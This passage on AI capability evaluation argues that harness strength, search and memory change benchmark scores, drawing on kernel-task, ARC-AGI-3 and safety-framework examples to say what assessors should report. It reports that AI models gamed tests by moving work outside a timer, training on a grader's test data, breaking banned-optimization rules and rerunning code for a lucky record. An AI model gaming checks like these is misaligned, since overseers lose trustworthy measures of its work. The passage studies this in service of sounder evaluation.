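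The objection about tasks without a fast, reliable score is correct and limits the conclusion. An evolutionary search can't select good answers without a way to distinguish them from bad ones. When Anthropic asked its staff what Claude Mythos Preview lacked compared with an entry-level researcher, their answers included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, and taste. None of these has an evaluator that returns a score in a few seconds.

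A test score is a lower bound only if the score is valid, so an unsound evaluator is worse than none. Anthropic describes two cases in the system cards that report its model tests. In a task about speeding up the training of a small language model, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded trials with such problems, and people checked every trial that set a maximum score.

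A more persistent harness can make a model more likely to break a task's rules. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the harness repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more to succeed. On two versions of a kernel task that banned certain optimizations, this often led recent Claude models to use them anyway, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic decided that those scores measured a mixture of skill and willingness to break the rules, and stopped relying on either version.

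Repeated measurement can also inflate a score slightly. During an optimization job at Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the stable median was about 7.58. That 1.4% difference is far too small to explain the gains from a better harness described below, but it is enough to produce a false record in a contest decided by the third decimal.

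### A kernel task with two harnesses

Good assessors already give models tools and many attempts, so a search may add less to their results. METR did this in RE-Bench, its 2024 test of AI research skills, and scored models and human experts on the best of several attempts, which captured successes that an average would have hidden. METR reported that most of the models' solutions scored close to zero, but o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a kernel that beat the work of all nine experts.

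Anthropic likewise gives its models tools, refines the prompts by studying failures, runs 30 trials of each test and usually reports the best. Its kernel results therefore show what a better harness can add to a test that is already fairly strong. The task is to speed up a program as much as possible. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speed-up would take an expert about one hour, a 200-fold one eight hours and a 300-fold one 40 hours.

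| Model | Harness | Best speed-up | Equivalent expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | standard | 252× | 8 to 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 190× | just under 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427× | over 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | standard | 399× | over 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 fell just short of the eight-hour mark with the standard harness but passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental one. Anthropic inferred that current tools were limiting some of the model's capability, which it calls an overhang. Mythos Preview later reached a similar speed-up with the standard harness. This one case suggests that testing a model with an unusually strong harness can give an early indication of what a later model will do with a standard one.

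Luck may account for part of the difference. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6's best result is lower than Opus 4.5's, although Anthropic describes the newer model's performance on the task as substantially higher. If the best of many trials can rank two models in the wrong order, it can also exaggerate the gap between two harnesses. In its account of the task, Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimental harness works or how many trials used it, so outsiders can't tell whether it stored earlier solutions or just used more compute.

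Harnesses can also contain bugs. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a context of 200,000 tokens when they could handle a million. It tested Opus 4.6 again and the scores hardly changed, but on a longer task the same bug might have lowered a score without anyone noticing.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

Scores can change even more when no search is involved. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness offers every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden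 reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. These are the scores and rounded costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
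| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both run at maximum effort, the Provider Adapter scores 36 percentage points higher and costs a third less, so extra spending can't explain the gain. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. The model's main problem was losing its earlier reasoning, but someone who had seen only the Standard results might have concluded that it needed more reasoning effort.

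These results support the general claim that testing a model in one harness can't establish its ceiling. They aren't evidence that islands or archives help, because neither harness has an evolutionary database. No evaluator ranks the model's attempts, and no store of scored programs supplies examples. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model can't see its score.

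OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings, and it benefits from settings that raise its own models' scores. But ARC Prize later tested Astra, including on games that aren't public, and found a large effect too.

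ARC Prize will continue to report both scores. It keeps the Standard harness because models from different companies are easier to compare under the same conditions. That is a sound reason to use a weak harness, but the resulting score doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do.

Mixing the two kinds of score causes a different error. Many reports, including one from the technology news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra's score is eight times Sol's instead of nearly thirteen times, so part of the apparent improvement came from the harness rather than the new model.

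ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. The model wrote its own search algorithms and planners for individual games, much as other models have written solvers for packing circles. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

### What assessors say about harness strength

Concern about harnesses is older than the current frameworks. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a trained model without expensive retraining, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding (another name for a harness).

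Google now says it seeks to use appropriate scaffolding and computing power in its tests, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with the model. It doesn't specify how much is appropriate. It acknowledges that others may work much harder to bring out a model's capabilities than it does in testing, and that its tests should therefore be conservative.

Google makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. It may therefore also judge a model by how much the model speeds up Google's own research. The 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time would be evidence of such a speedup. Google's assumption about effort is plausible for AI research as a whole, but less so for one narrow task, because a small team could easily put more effort into that task than the developer put into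 a test.

A safety margin is another way to allow for weak tests, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro's total score was substantially below the threshold that triggers a closer look, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical levels for AI research.

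The safety margin has to be larger than the gain a better harness could bring. In the kernel task, one change of harness raised the model's result from the equivalent of less than eight hours of expert work to more than 40, so a margin of a few hours would have been too small. Assessors can estimate the margin needed for each task by testing a model with an ordinary harness and a much stronger one.

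Anthropic has had to rely on opinion instead, because Opus 4.6 passed most of the company's automated research tests and they could no longer rule anything out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The survey asked whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five and found that they had either meant an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed three months of work could produce such a replacement. Because Anthropic followed up only with the people who had said yes, the follow-up could only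 lower the number of yes answers.

In the same survey for Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants considered the model a replacement already, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. This time, Anthropic didn't ask them to clarify their answers, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. The question is good because it covers a better harness than the one people are using, but the answers are forecasts, since nobody has built that harness yet.

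### Which tasks the finding covers

The argument applies most directly to tasks that a program can score quickly and reliably, such as speeding up code, designing algorithms, packing shapes and scheduling jobs. For these tasks, an assessor should expect somebody to run a search, and a single attempt is weak evidence of the best result the model can help produce.

Tasks scored only as pass or fail gain less from stored programs, because a near miss scores no better than an attempt that fails completely. Repeated attempts can still help a great deal, and partial credit would let a search build on near misses. Where no automatic score exists, evolutionary search helps little, though the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that better memory could still raise performance.

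A job can contain both kinds of work. AI research, for example, includes speeding up kernels and deciding which experiment to run next. A search that improves the kernels refutes a ceiling only on that part of the job. Staff at Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some human help, but struggled to revise its plans and lacked taste. So it may still be true that the model can't replace a researcher, even though the kernel scores no longer support that claim.

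### What an assessor has to report

Other people can check a ceiling claim only if they know how the assessor tested the model. The results above suggest what the report should include:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the same harness |
| What the harness keeps between calls | keeping reasoning and condensing the history almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
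| Every score, with the number of attempts | the best scores alone put Opus 4.6 behind Opus 4.5 on the kernel task |
| Budget and time limits | programs in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* did much better with 20 seconds to run than with five |
| Help from people | the minimum-overlap search did much worse without its starting program |
| Checks on the winning answers | Mythos Preview got high scores by avoiding the timer and training on the test data |

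For a task with an automatic score, the assessor should also run independent sampling and at least one search on the same budget. A simple loop would be a reasonable first choice, since full databases have not clearly outperformed simple loops. Running ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods cost Gideoni and colleagues more than $70 per problem, which is small compared with the cost of four weeks of an engineer's time. The results should include a plot of the best score against money spent, because a score still rising at the end of the test is not a limit.

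A developer could make a checkable claim by reporting that a model's best speed-up was 150× with two named harnesses and up to $1,000 per task, and that the last doubling of the budget raised it by 2%. Anyone with another harness and $1,000 could then look for a higher speed-up. If they found a valid speed-up of 200×, the developer's safety margin would have to cover at least that much.
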